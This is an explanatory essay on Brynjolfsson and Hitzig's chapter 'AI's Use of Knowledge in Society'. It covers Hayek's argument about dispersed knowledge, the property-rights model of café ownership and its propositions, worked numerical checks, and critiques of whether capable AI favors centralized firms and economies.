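# "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society": Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on Hayek, AI and centralization

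## Hayek's argument and the question the chapter asks

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very capable AI undercuts a famous case for decentralized economic decisions. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, made that case in 1945, arguing that the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among countless people, so they should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can turn much of this knowledge into something a central office can own, and can let that office take in far more information than a human staff could. They conclude that central control becomes more feasible and more efficient where decisions in different places depend on one another.

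Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and studies the economics of information technology. Zoë Hitzig is an economist and poet who was a Junior Fellow at Harvard from 2023 to 2026. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's slides (2025) list OpenAI among her affiliations, while the chapter lists only Harvard. According to Harvard's notice of a 2026 talk, she has since left OpenAI and written an op-ed about her decision. She is an incoming assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, which now lists her at the Anthropic Institute.

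Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented the work on 18 September 2025 at a Stanford workshop of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It became chapter 12 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which Brynjolfsson edited with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. In their introduction, the editors recall telling contributors to suspend disbelief, assume that the technology exists and think through what follows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use "transformative AI" to mean AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can do. They borrow the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Their argument is therefore conditional on AI reaching that level, and they treat doubts about whether it will as objections to the premise of the whole volume.

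The model changed around the time of the workshop. The slides have two parties, a local "entrepreneur" and a headquarters, and Goldfarb's comment on the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, still describes that version. The full text has a headquarters and two local managers, so from the start the model includes the gain from directing two sites together. This text is dated September 2025, and some of its references list access dates eleven days after the talk. The visible changes since then are small changes in tone. In the abstract on NBER's page for the chapter, "shifts" has become "can shift" in the claim about AI's effect on the best place for control, and "conditions" has become "choices and conditions" in the claim about what may still favor decentralization. These edits don't change the two channels or the predictions.

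### The calculation debate

Hayek wrote his essay late in a debate about socialism. In 1920 his fellow Austrian Ludwig von Mises had published the essay known in English as *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises imagined a state that owns all the means of production but lets people choose freely among consumer goods. Shops could still learn what people want, but machines, mines and factories would have no prices, because the state would own them all and nobody would buy or sell them. A planner choosing between a coal-fired power station and a dam could list the steel, cement and labor each requires, but would have no common unit in which to add them up. Mises concluded that rational economic calculation under socialism was impossible.

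Oskar Lange, in 1936, and Abba Lerner, in 1938, answered on behalf of the planners. Lange accepted that planners need prices that reflect scarcity but denied that only private owners could generate them. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarizes his alternative as trial and error. A planning board announces a price for, say, steel, and the managers of state enterprises treat it as given when they decide how much to use or make. The board raises the price if steel runs short and lowers it if steel piles up. It needs no stock exchange or private owners, and it seems to need very little information, since shortages and surpluses are easy to see.

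Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument to what he saw as the real economic problem, how to use knowledge that no one possesses as a whole. He granted that someone with all the relevant facts about resources, techniques and preferences would face a problem "purely one of logic", and that economists had already worked out the conditions for solving it. But nobody has all those facts, because they exist as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by different people.

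Hayek thought that everyone who allocates resources plans, so the dispute is about who does the planning. Central planning gives the job to one authority, and competition divides it among many people. Hayek placed a "halfway house" between them, the delegation of planning to organized industries, "or, in other words, monopoly". He gave it a single sentence, remarking that few people like it when they see it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction of larger firms and more concentrated industries is closer to this halfway house than to the Soviet-style planning that the debate was about.

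### What Hayek thought a center could not know

Three separate claims run through the essay, and AI bears on each of them differently.

Hayek's best-known point is that much useful knowledge is local. He called it "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" and distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which he conceded a panel of well-chosen experts might command best. For example, somebody knows of a machine that stands idle half the day, or of surplus stock that could tide a factory over an interruption in supplies. A shipper earns a living by using cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows little except which opportunities are open this week. Such knowledge, Hayek wrote, "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what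 matter for a particular decision.

Only some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words, though later writers often describe all of it that way. Hayek points to the tacit kind when he mentions how much a person still has to learn on the job after theoretical training. The shipper, though, could tell a planner which vessel has room in its hold. The shipper keeps an advantage because that fact is small, local and soon out of date. A technology that records such facts as they arise would threaten that advantage even if it captured no tacit skill.

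Hayek's second claim is that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". He accused planners of assuming that modern industry needs important decisions only at long intervals, as when a firm builds a new plant. He admitted that drawing up a comprehensive plan would be far less difficult if detailed plans could stand for years. In practice, a manager has to work every day to keep costs from rising, and goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. Even a large mechanized plant needs roof tiles and stationery at times no one can foresee. Hayek therefore preferred to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", because a central board that gathers all the facts before issuing orders will act on outdated information.

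Someone who knows only the immediate surroundings, however, cannot tell how a decision fits into the rest of the economy. Hayek's claim about prices addresses this problem, and he illustrated it with tin. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a mine closes. The price rises, and tin users economize without needing to know which of the two has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek compared producers in this position to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He allowed that one mind holding all the information might "just conceptually" have reached the same result, but he was impressed by how little each person had to know.

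The chapter's model has a direct counterpart to local knowledge, and it represents the difficulty of handling too many facts at once as a limit on what headquarters can process. Headquarters and managers bargain over what they jointly produce, but the model has no market prices from which either could learn about conditions elsewhere. So it does not directly compare central control with the price system Hayek defended.

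Whether AI affects Hayek's argument depends on how the argument is read. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) gives a strict reading, on which the nature of knowledge itself makes decentralization necessary, so AI does not change the conclusion. Hayek's opening supports this reading by saying that the data "can never be so given" to a single mind. A few paragraphs later, however, he compares central planning with decentralization. He writes that which works better depends on whether people are more likely to succeed in putting all the dispersed knowledge at the disposal of one authority or in giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. That depends partly on the cost of collecting, moving and using information, which AI changes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig need this comparative reading, which seems to fit the essay better, but it also allows AI to favor decentralization,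 because AI can carry knowledge to individuals too.

### Who owns the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig analyze Hayek's claim using the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. The theory starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. No contract can cover every situation, and some kinds of effort cannot be written into one because no court could check them. When something happens that the contract does not cover, the owner of an asset decides how it is used. Economists call this authority a residual right of control. It affects each party's bargaining power because it determines what each could keep if the relationship broke down.

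In a chain of cafés with a head office and local managers, one manager could spend months learning what the neighborhood likes to eat and which nearby suppliers are reliable. If the effort costs her the equivalent of $30,000 and would raise the café's profit by $50,000, it is worth doing. But the head office cannot write a contract that requires her to "learn the neighborhood", so she must make the effort first and negotiate her share of the profit afterwards.

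Whether she learns the neighborhood depends on who owns the café. If the chain owns the premises and the ovens, she has nowhere to use her knowledge if the talks fail. She and the head office split the extra $50,000 evenly, and her $25,000 share leaves her with a loss. She foresees this and doesn't make the effort. If she owns the café and could earn $40,000 of the gain without the chain, she can insist on that amount plus half of the remaining $10,000. Her share is then $45,000, which makes the effort worthwhile.

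The head office also makes investments that no contract can specify, in recipes or in the chain's reputation, and it may invest less if the managers own the assets. So an asset should generally go to the party whose investment matters most and responds most to owning it. In the chapter, the parties choose the arrangement together before anyone invests, so they have reason to pick the one that produces the largest total value.

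Brynjolfsson and Hitzig fit Hayek into this scheme by treating the manager's local knowledge as an "information asset", alongside the physical café. The café is worth nothing to anyone without that knowledge. If the knowledge is inalienable, meaning that the manager cannot transfer it to another owner, the manager should own the café too. Hayek reached the same conclusion by a somewhat different argument. His argument depends on who has the knowledge, whereas the property rights theory also takes into account who has a reason to acquire it.

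The difference shows in how Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek. They cite his remark that others can use a person's unique information only if the decisions depending on it "are left to him", but omit the end of his sentence, "or are made with his active coöperation". Hayek thus allowed for a center that decides with the willing help of the person on the spot. In the café, the manager bargains with her willingness to help, which the head office may no longer need once AI has recorded what she knows.

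### Earlier versions of the idea

Organizational economists had long held that the same people should have both the relevant knowledge and the decision rights, meaning the authority to decide how an asset is used. Michael Jensen and William Meckling made this point in 1992. A firm can either give the decision to whoever has the knowledge or give the knowledge to whoever decides. Brynjolfsson added information to the property rights framework in a 1994 article, *Information Assets, Technology, and Organization*. The chapter follows that article in assuming that a physical asset is useless without the matching knowledge.

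Brynjolfsson's later writing drew out the idea's political implications. In 2021 he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote a working paper titled *Big AI Can Centralize Decision-Making and Power—And That's a Problem*. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he warned against building AI chiefly to imitate people. He argued that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them, but keep a claim on what they help to produce when machines assist them. He tied this to alienability, arguing that people keep power while their knowledge exists only in their heads, and that power can gather elsewhere once others can extract and own that knowledge.

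Other writers approached the subject through planning. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski presented giant corporations as working examples of planning that socialists could build on. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu discussed planning with AI in a 2023 essay, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count the essay among earlier policy-minded works similar in spirit to their own.

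Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) add a single model in which AI both makes local knowledge transferable and increases how much information headquarters can process. They use it to derive conditions under which central ownership produces more than local ownership, which makes clear what assumptions the conclusion depends on. They also predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less discretion for local managers, all of which researchers can check against data. They extend the analysis to AI that matches people at every cognitive task, a case that earlier studies of information technology and firm size had not considered.

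The model describes one headquarters and its managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present its lessons as bearing on "firms, sectors, and indeed entire economies", and Agrawal and colleagues go further in their introduction, crediting the two with showing that AI can make centralized decisions more efficient than markets "for the first time in history". Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts that the framework "appropriately highlights" a possible concentration of power inside organizations, but in a footnote he doubts that this supports conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. His doubt is justified, because a café chain that absorbs its managers' knowledge still buys its coffee beans at market prices and can still lose customers to other cafés. A planning board for a whole economy would have no market prices or competitors to guide it.

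## How AI could move local knowledge to the center

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start by showing that, with or without AI, one party should own two sites if the sites gain enough from joint direction. Local knowledge is an obstacle to single ownership, but AI could remove that obstacle by making the knowledge transferable.

### Two managers and a headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two managers, each of whom works with one physical asset, such as a café. The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then chooses how much to invest in things no contract can cover, such as the café manager's effort to learn the neighborhood. Each extra unit of investment costs more than the last. Finally, the business produces its output and the parties divide the proceeds.

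Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds to a group. The three parties could join the group one at a time in six different orders, and the average treats each order as equally likely. In each order, a party's contribution is how much more the group can produce, using the assets its members own, once that party joins.

In two of the six orders, a manager arrives first and adds what she could produce alone. She adds the same amount in the one order where she finds only the other manager in the room, because the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. Her solo output therefore has a weight of 1/2. In one order she finds only headquarters there, so what those two can produce together has a weight of 1/6. In the remaining two she arrives last, so the output of all three has a weight of 1/3.

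The same weights determine how hard she works at learning the neighborhood. One more unit of effort earns her a third of what it adds when all three cooperate, plus a sixth of what it adds when only she and headquarters do, plus half of what it adds when she is on her own. She stops when that sum no longer covers the cost of the extra unit. Because she collects only part of what her effort is worth to the group, she tends to do too little, and so do the others. An arrangement that strengthens everyone's incentives therefore produces more value in total.

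### When headquarters should own both cafés

The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which operating the cafés together multiplies the yield of a unit of investment, so at λ = 1 operating them together adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the marginal value of a manager's investment that she could realize without headquarters.

Let v be what one more unit of the manager's effort adds when she works with headquarters and has only her own café. If the managers own the cafés, her deal with headquarters contributes v/6 to her incentive and her solo fallback contributes αv/2. If headquarters owns them, she has no café and so no fallback. But she and headquarters would have both cafés even if the other manager stayed out, so the contribution from her deal with headquarters rises to λv/6. The part of her incentive that depends on both managers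 and headquarters working together is the same in either case.

Central ownership therefore gives a manager the stronger incentive when λv/6 is larger than v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, because it then has a fallback. This gives Proposition 1, which states that centralized ownership yields more than decentralized ownership if λ exceeds 1 + 3α. With no local autonomy (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough, but if a manager could realize half the value alone, λ would have to exceed 2.5.

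The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Below the threshold, central ownership weakens the managers' incentives or leaves them unchanged, but it can still be the better arrangement if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

In this result, common ownership changes what the parties could do if one manager stayed out, which affects their bargaining positions and therefore their investments. It doesn't make the cafés any better coordinated, because the three parties always reach agreement in the end and the cafés then operate together whoever owns them. In the chapter's prose the benefit is more direct, because a central hub chooses compatible actions for all the sites and enforces them.

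### What changes when knowledge can move

The managers also have local knowledge, without which a café is worthless. If this knowledge is inalienable and headquarters owns both cafés, a deal between headquarters and only one manager leaves the other café useless to them, because the person who understands it is absent. The multiplier then no longer applies. Headquarters also gains no fallback from owning cafés that it can't run alone.

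The one remaining difference is the manager's own fallback, which she has only if she owns her café. So when knowledge is inalienable, the managers should own the physical assets (Proposition 2), however large λ is.

If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own each café together with the information needed to run it. The café and the information then work as a single asset, and Proposition 1 applies again.

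For example, if λ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 1.3. Suppose one more unit of a manager's effort adds 18 when all three parties cooperate, 12 when she works with headquarters and one café, and 1.2 when she works alone.

| Part of the manager's incentive | Manager owns the café | Headquarters owns it, knowledge inalienable | Headquarters owns it, knowledge transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate (weight 1/3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
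| Manager and headquarters only (weight 1/6) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Manager alone (weight 1/2) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8.6 | 8 | 9 |

She has more reason to invest as an owner than under central ownership while her knowledge stays with her, but the reverse is true once headquarters can hold it, because the 12 in the middle row becomes 18.

This reversal comes from the gains from coordination, not from transferability alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's slides include a simpler model with one local entrepreneur and no coordination multiplier. In that model, when knowledge is transferable, either side could be the better owner, depending on whose investment is worth more.

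### How AI could capture what managers know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI makes knowledge transferable. The simplest is digitizing records. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which trucks ran half empty, or which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. In their 2025 text they point to Walmart's Data Café in Bentonville, Arkansas, where they say machine learning on detailed sales data can reverse that advantage. The shopkeeper could always have written such facts down, but recording and sending so many of them used to cost too much. It is still hard to tell from sales data what customers would have bought if the shop had stocked it.

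AI can also extract tacit skill, and the evidence for this is stronger. In a 2025 article, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from millions of earlier conversations, including those of the firm's best workers (Leigh 2026, *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*). It suggested questions to ask and ways to explain an answer. Productivity rose by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled agents. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience matched colleagues with six.

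The study supports the claim that AI can move tacit knowledge, because the AI picked up at least some skill that workers had never written down. But that skill went to other front-line workers, who still handled the customers themselves, so the study doesn't show that moving knowledge also moves decisions to headquarters.

The third way is for AI to find patterns that no person knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples include protein structures and the detection of payment fraud, and the studies they cite, published between 2018 and 2022, long predate today's systems. A bank's fraud model can detect signals across millions of transactions that no branch employee would notice. The branch never had this knowledge, so none of it moved from the branch to the center. The formal model doesn't cover this case, since all its information assets start with the managers. Yet this case may be the best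 argument for centralization, because one branch handles too few transactions for anyone there to find the pattern.

Much workplace knowledge still stays with the people who have it. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to share tacit knowledge among colleagues, attributes this mostly to a lack of time and of occasions for informal exchange. It also cites research that found that deliberately hiding knowledge is widespread and that competition is one of the causes. A café manager has a similar motive to withhold what she knows if she expects a recording of her skill to weaken her position. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) nevertheless expect experts to hand over their skill. They describe a "Codifier's Curse," in which senior professionals find it individually rational to turn their experience into the data that trains their replacements.

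Someone also has to keep the knowledge up to date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the manager's further effort is just as valuable after headquarters owns her knowledge. In the example, if the transfer made her effort 5 percent less valuable, her incentive would fall from 9 to 8.55, below the 8.6 she would have as an owner who kept her knowledge to herself. AI could avoid the problem by learning about the neighborhood directly, but then the argument depends on AI collecting new local knowledge as well as copying what the manager already knows.

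Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a related danger for society. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarizes their work, explains that people who study their own problems usually also pick up general knowledge, and so add to what society knows. Good personal advice from AI gives them less reason to study. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly enough. Better pooling of what people learn raises welfare and makes this collapse less likely. A headquarters that gathers its managers' knowledge might therefore help, provided the managers keep learning.

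### Whether this is Hayek's problem

Hayek worried that a central authority would make bad decisions because it didn't know enough, but that can't happen in this model. When headquarters owns a café it doesn't understand, the manager sells headquarters her cooperation, and together they put the café to its best use. The only loss is that she learns less about the neighborhood beforehand, because her incentive is 8 instead of 8.6.

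The assumption that "bargaining is efficient", as the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig slides put it, comes from the underlying theory. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains that in the original models both sides can see what the contract has left out, so they bargain to an efficient outcome. Losses arise only because people invested too little beforehand. Hart calls the models' inability to explain inefficiency after the investments "a significant limitation", since earlier economists had argued convincingly that firms exist partly to reduce such inefficiency.

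This omission could bias the comparison in either direction. A real head office may overrule a manager out of ignorance, so the model probably understates the harm from central ownership while knowledge stays local. It may therefore also understate what a company gains by obtaining that knowledge. On the other hand, knowledge in the model is either transferable or not, so a head office can't mistake last month's sales data for complete information and order the wrong stock. Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot was largely about mistakes of this kind.

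In the model, headquarters also can't misjudge what its supplies or products are worth, because the value of whatever each group can produce is given. In practice, a company learns these values partly from market prices. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside an organization works only when outside markets supply those prices, and that AI doesn't change this. A café chain meets this condition because it still buys and sells in markets.

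### Knowledge can also move outward

Goldfarb questions the assumption that the important tacit knowledge is local. In a franchise, headquarters often has the hard-to-copy skill in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could pass headquarters' skill to the franchisees. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand, plan inventory and analyze customers without belonging to a chain.

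Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, combining it with local assets can make decentralization feasible where it wasn't before. But they argue that the center keeps its advantage when interdependence is strong (high λ and low α).

That reply is correct for given values of λ and α, but AI could change them. Goldfarb's restaurant owner can do more alone than before, so α has risen. If α goes from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, the manager's incentive as an owner rises from 8.6 to 9.2, above the 9 she would have under central ownership. The threshold for λ rises to 1.6, so Proposition 1 no longer supports central ownership. The outcome then depends largely on why the cafés gain from working together. AI can help an independent owner forecast demand, but it can't give her a share in a chain's reputation or its bulk discounts.

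### Knowledge the center may still lack

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge limits to their argument. AI trained on past data can fail in rare situations, and people often learn from fewer examples. A toddler may recognize elephants after seeing a couple of pictures. People are also better at physical skills, such as folding laundry, and at reading faces and voices. Predictions about customers work less well when their tastes are highly idiosyncratic. In their slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer, "Yes – but fights the premise of the workshop!"

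This is a fair answer for rare cases, because AI that could do all human cognitive work would also reason well from a few examples. It is weaker for laundry and tastes. Folding laundry isn't purely cognitive work, although a worker can do the folding while headquarters makes the decisions. With tastes, the problem is access. The AI at headquarters, no matter how capable it is, can't use what a customer told the manager this morning without a record of the conversation.

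*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's broader argument about missing data. In one of his examples, 160 research teams used machine learning and years of unusually rich data to predict what would happen to families over the following year, and did only slightly better than chance. But a local decision-maker usually lacks the missing data too, so she has an advantage in unpredictable situations only if she notices changes sooner or can respond to them faster.

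The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay directed partly at Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that more recording wouldn't solve the problem, because someone has already selected what goes into the data. In its example, a business owner asks a bank manager for more time to repay a loan. The manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the contrast with earlier meetings. A bank that wanted to train AI on such meetings might keep the transcript, some financial figures and the outcome of the loan, but lose the handshake and the pauses. Deciding what to keep is part of the judgment the bank hoped to reproduce.

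One reply the Cosmos Institute essay considers is that cars now drive themselves, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the car could replace a driver's skill. Another is that AI that dealt with clients directly might learn what to look for without anyone telling it. The Institute answers that driving is a much narrower task than interpreting people, and that a system trained toward a goal can't judge whether the goal is the right one. One reader, commenting on the essay, replied that predictions about what AI will be bad at "have not had a great decade".

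The selection problem seems to be real but a matter of degree. Video and audio can preserve the posture and the pauses, and repayment records eventually show whether the chosen data were good enough. The manager's attention is selective too. An imperfect copy of her judgment is enough for the bank if the gains from coordination outweigh what the copy misses.

The essay's other objection is that competition creates knowledge that didn't exist before. This objection would apply even if the recording were perfect. The essay retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. The toy is just marbles in a clear container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought of acting on them. Entrepreneurs notice such opportunities, and nobody knows whether an idea is worth anything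 until someone risks money on it.

Sony's Walkman is the essay's main business example. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company, after market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. But Morita was at the top of a large corporation, so this is also a case of the center overruling its specialists. Customers were free to buy the product or ignore it, which is how he learned that he was right. A big company can make such discoveries by testing its ideas on customers who have that choice, while a planner whose customers have nowhere else to go would find it much harder.

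The objection still partly applies to a café chain. A hundred independent owners can try a hundred menus, and a strange idea needs only one of them to back it. A head office can run trials too, but it chooses which ones, and it may never try an idea it considers foolish. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out this problem because it assumes the parties already know what their assets can produce. AI might reduce the problem. Another commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay suggested that AI could help large firms evaluate ideas that their employees now leave to pursue in startups.

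The reader who distrusted predictions about AI's weaknesses accepted the Cosmos Institute essay's case against a fully planned economy. But the reader noted that the essay doesn't rule out an economy far more centralized than today's, which is closer to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. How much discovery such an economy would lose is an open question. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning systems in a simulation, but the production recipes are fixed and, as the paper acknowledges, the systems don't face a common discovery problem.

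## How much a central decision-maker can process

Even if AI moved everything the café managers know to the head office, someone there would still have to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this second limit from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people can consider only so much when making a choice, which economists call bounded rationality. The chapter cites an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. Hiring more people helps only up to a point, because they pass information on late, misunderstand one another and sometimes have reasons to distort what they report.

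Companies cope by keeping most matters away from the top. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, another chapter of the NBER volume, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs call this "management by exception". They quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors and wrote in 1924 that routine details "never get up to us". This saves senior people time, but nobody sees how routine decisions in a hundred cafés affect one another.

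A central hub reduces the number of communication links needed. If 100 cafés coordinated directly, each would need a link to the other 99, for a total of 9,900 one-way links. With a hub, they would need only 100. But the hub would have to be able to process all the information itself.

### The threshold for central ownership

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend their two-manager model to N managers, each with a café and transferable knowledge of it. Headquarters can process at most K̄ cafés in one decision cycle. If it owns all N cafés, the coordination multiplier λ applies only to the ones it can process.

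The bargaining works as before. A manager's solo fallback still has a weight of 1/2. The full group has a weight of 1/(N + 1) and contributes the same to her incentive whoever owns the cafés. The partial groups that include her and headquarters have a combined weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)).

In those partial groups, central ownership makes an extra unit of effort worth λv at each of the K̄ cafés that headquarters processes, and nothing at the others. Under decentralized ownership the extra unit is worth v at all N cafés, and each manager also has her fallback, αv/2. Adding up these incentives, on the assumption that all managers are alike, gives Proposition 3. Centralized ownership yields more than decentralized ownership if

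λ > (N/K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with local autonomy of 0.1, the threshold falls steeply as capacity grows:

| Cafés headquarters can process (K̄) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 74 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

If directing the cafés together raises the yield of effort by 50% (λ = 1.5), the condition holds only once headquarters can process information from 74 of them. The condition depends on capacity relative to the chain's size, so doubling both brings the chain no closer to meeting it.

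### Testing the result

The following checks are not in the chapter. They suggest that Proposition 3 depends heavily on what the model assumes about partial groups.

Central ownership looks worse than it should because a café that headquarters owns but can't process is assumed to be worth nothing in a partial group, as if it had closed. If it instead operated like any uncoordinated café, the threshold at K̄ = 10 would be about 2.0 rather than 11.0.

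A more important assumption also favors central ownership. The partial group a manager joins usually already includes headquarters and some other managers. Under decentralized ownership those managers bring their own cafés, so headquarters could direct several cafés together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume elsewhere that any café gains the multiplier when it operates alongside at least one other, and they apply this gain to the full group under either form of ownership. But their formula applies it to partial groups only if headquarters owns the cafés.

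Suppose partial groups earn the gain too. Central ownership then improves a manager's position in a partial group only when she and headquarters are alone, because headquarters has the other cafés even though their managers are absent. That case has a weight of just 1/(N(N + 1)), while her solo fallback keeps its weight of 1/2. With enough capacity for every café, central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive only if

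λ > 1 + αN(N + 1)/2.

With α = 0.1, λ would have to exceed 6.5 for ten managers, compared with 1.12 in the chapter, and 506 for a hundred. Both formulas give 1 + 3α for two managers, so Proposition 1 is unaffected. In a large chain, though, who owns the cafés barely affects the gains from coordination, while a manager's fallback still matters just as much.

As with two managers, central ownership could still be better if headquarters' own investment matters enough. Goldfarb reads the argument this way in his summary, saying that headquarters' spending on AI models and computing benefits the whole chain, while a manager's know-how may benefit only her café. That may be true of AI, but it is an assumption about whose investment matters and doesn't follow from greater processing capacity.

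Adding up incentives causes a separate problem, because a larger total doesn't guarantee a larger surplus. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend the sum in a footnote as a measure of how expected surplus responds to investment, but each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 10 to the group, and a manager with an incentive of m supplies m units at a cost of m²/2. Two managers with incentives of 6 each produce a surplus of 84. Incentives of 10 and 3 add up to more but produce only 75.5. A headquarters that can process information about some of its cafés but not others creates this kind of imbalance.

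The proposition also compares only the two extremes, in which the head office owns all the cafés or none. A head office that can handle ten cafés could own those ten and leave the other ninety to their managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's slides describe something like this: "As K increases, more information assets move to the center." Chains would then grow gradually as AI improved, even before they could process 74 cafés out of 100. This seems a more natural basis for predicting larger firms than the all-or-nothing comparison.

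As in the two-manager model, even an overloaded headquarters never runs its cafés badly. The limit on processing affects only how hard people work beforehand, whereas Simon worried that people with too much to consider make worse choices.

### How AI increases capacity

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI raises K̄. Models can accept longer inputs, look up relevant records in large databases and use tools such as search and code. Better software makes each answer faster and cheaper, and some newer designs use only the parts of a model that a problem requires. In 2025, the chapter put the longest inputs at roughly 200,000 to 1 million tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a model reads.

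Since then, the larger change may be that more people can afford such long inputs. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, a catalogue of models that anyone can download, lists several that accept between 1.05 and 1.3 million tokens, at input prices of 10 to 14 cents per million. At those prices, a model could process 10,000 tokens about each of 100 cafés for less than 15 cents.

A model can read everything it is given and still use it poorly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) cites research showing that models overlook relevant facts in long inputs, depending on where the facts appear and how much irrelevant material surrounds them. Looking up records helps most when the model can tell which ones matter. Coordination is also harder than reading, because 100 cafés form 4,950 pairs, and the two cafés in any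 pair might affect each other.

A whole economy is a much larger problem. Chatterji and colleagues write that allocating scarce resources among people with diverse preferences remains computationally hard "even for highly advanced systems", though they allow that better methods may appear. They cite *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Cosma Shalizi's essay on socialist planning and computational complexity. They set aside the case of an AI capable enough to act as an omniscient planner, which could make firms obsolete.

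### Decisions that can't wait

Some decisions have to be local because signals take time to travel. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples include trading algorithms, drones in combat and rovers on Mars. They give the round-trip delay to Mars as about 4.3 to 21 minutes, but light takes roughly that long to go one way. The round trip takes about twice as long, which strengthens their point.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply in their slides that an AI economy "could still be vastly more centralized than today". That seems right for most businesses, since a café, for example, can wait a few milliseconds for a decision about its menu. A center can also delegate urgent decisions without giving up ownership. NASA owns its Mars rovers and plans their missions but lets them steer themselves.

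Contracts between AI agents would have gaps too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that machines may create new situations faster than contracts can cover them, so separate agents may need residual rights of control. The argument is good when the agents work for different owners. But a company that runs all the agents can instruct them to make the investments it could never write into a manager's contract, provided they follow instructions.

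Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede another exception for periods of turbulence and innovation, when quick reactions to local information are especially valuable. Hayek thought change was the source of all economic problems, so this exception could be large.

### One agent or many

AI might strengthen local decision-makers as much as the center. The slides' response to this possibility is "Maybe, but there's emerging evidence that single agents beat complex multi-agent set ups." The chapter cites two studies from 2025, and later research has had mixed results.

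Tran and Kiela gave single models and several kinds of team the same budget of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required connecting several facts. Except at the smallest budget, the single model did best or statistically tied with the best team. Their explanation is that messages between models in a team derive from the full information, so they can't contain more about the answer than it does. Teams become competitive when a single model makes poor use of a long input.

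Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a similar pattern across nine studies. Teams of models often look good because researchers compare them with one quick attempt by a single model, which uses far less computation. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models given several attempts or a comparable amount of computation.

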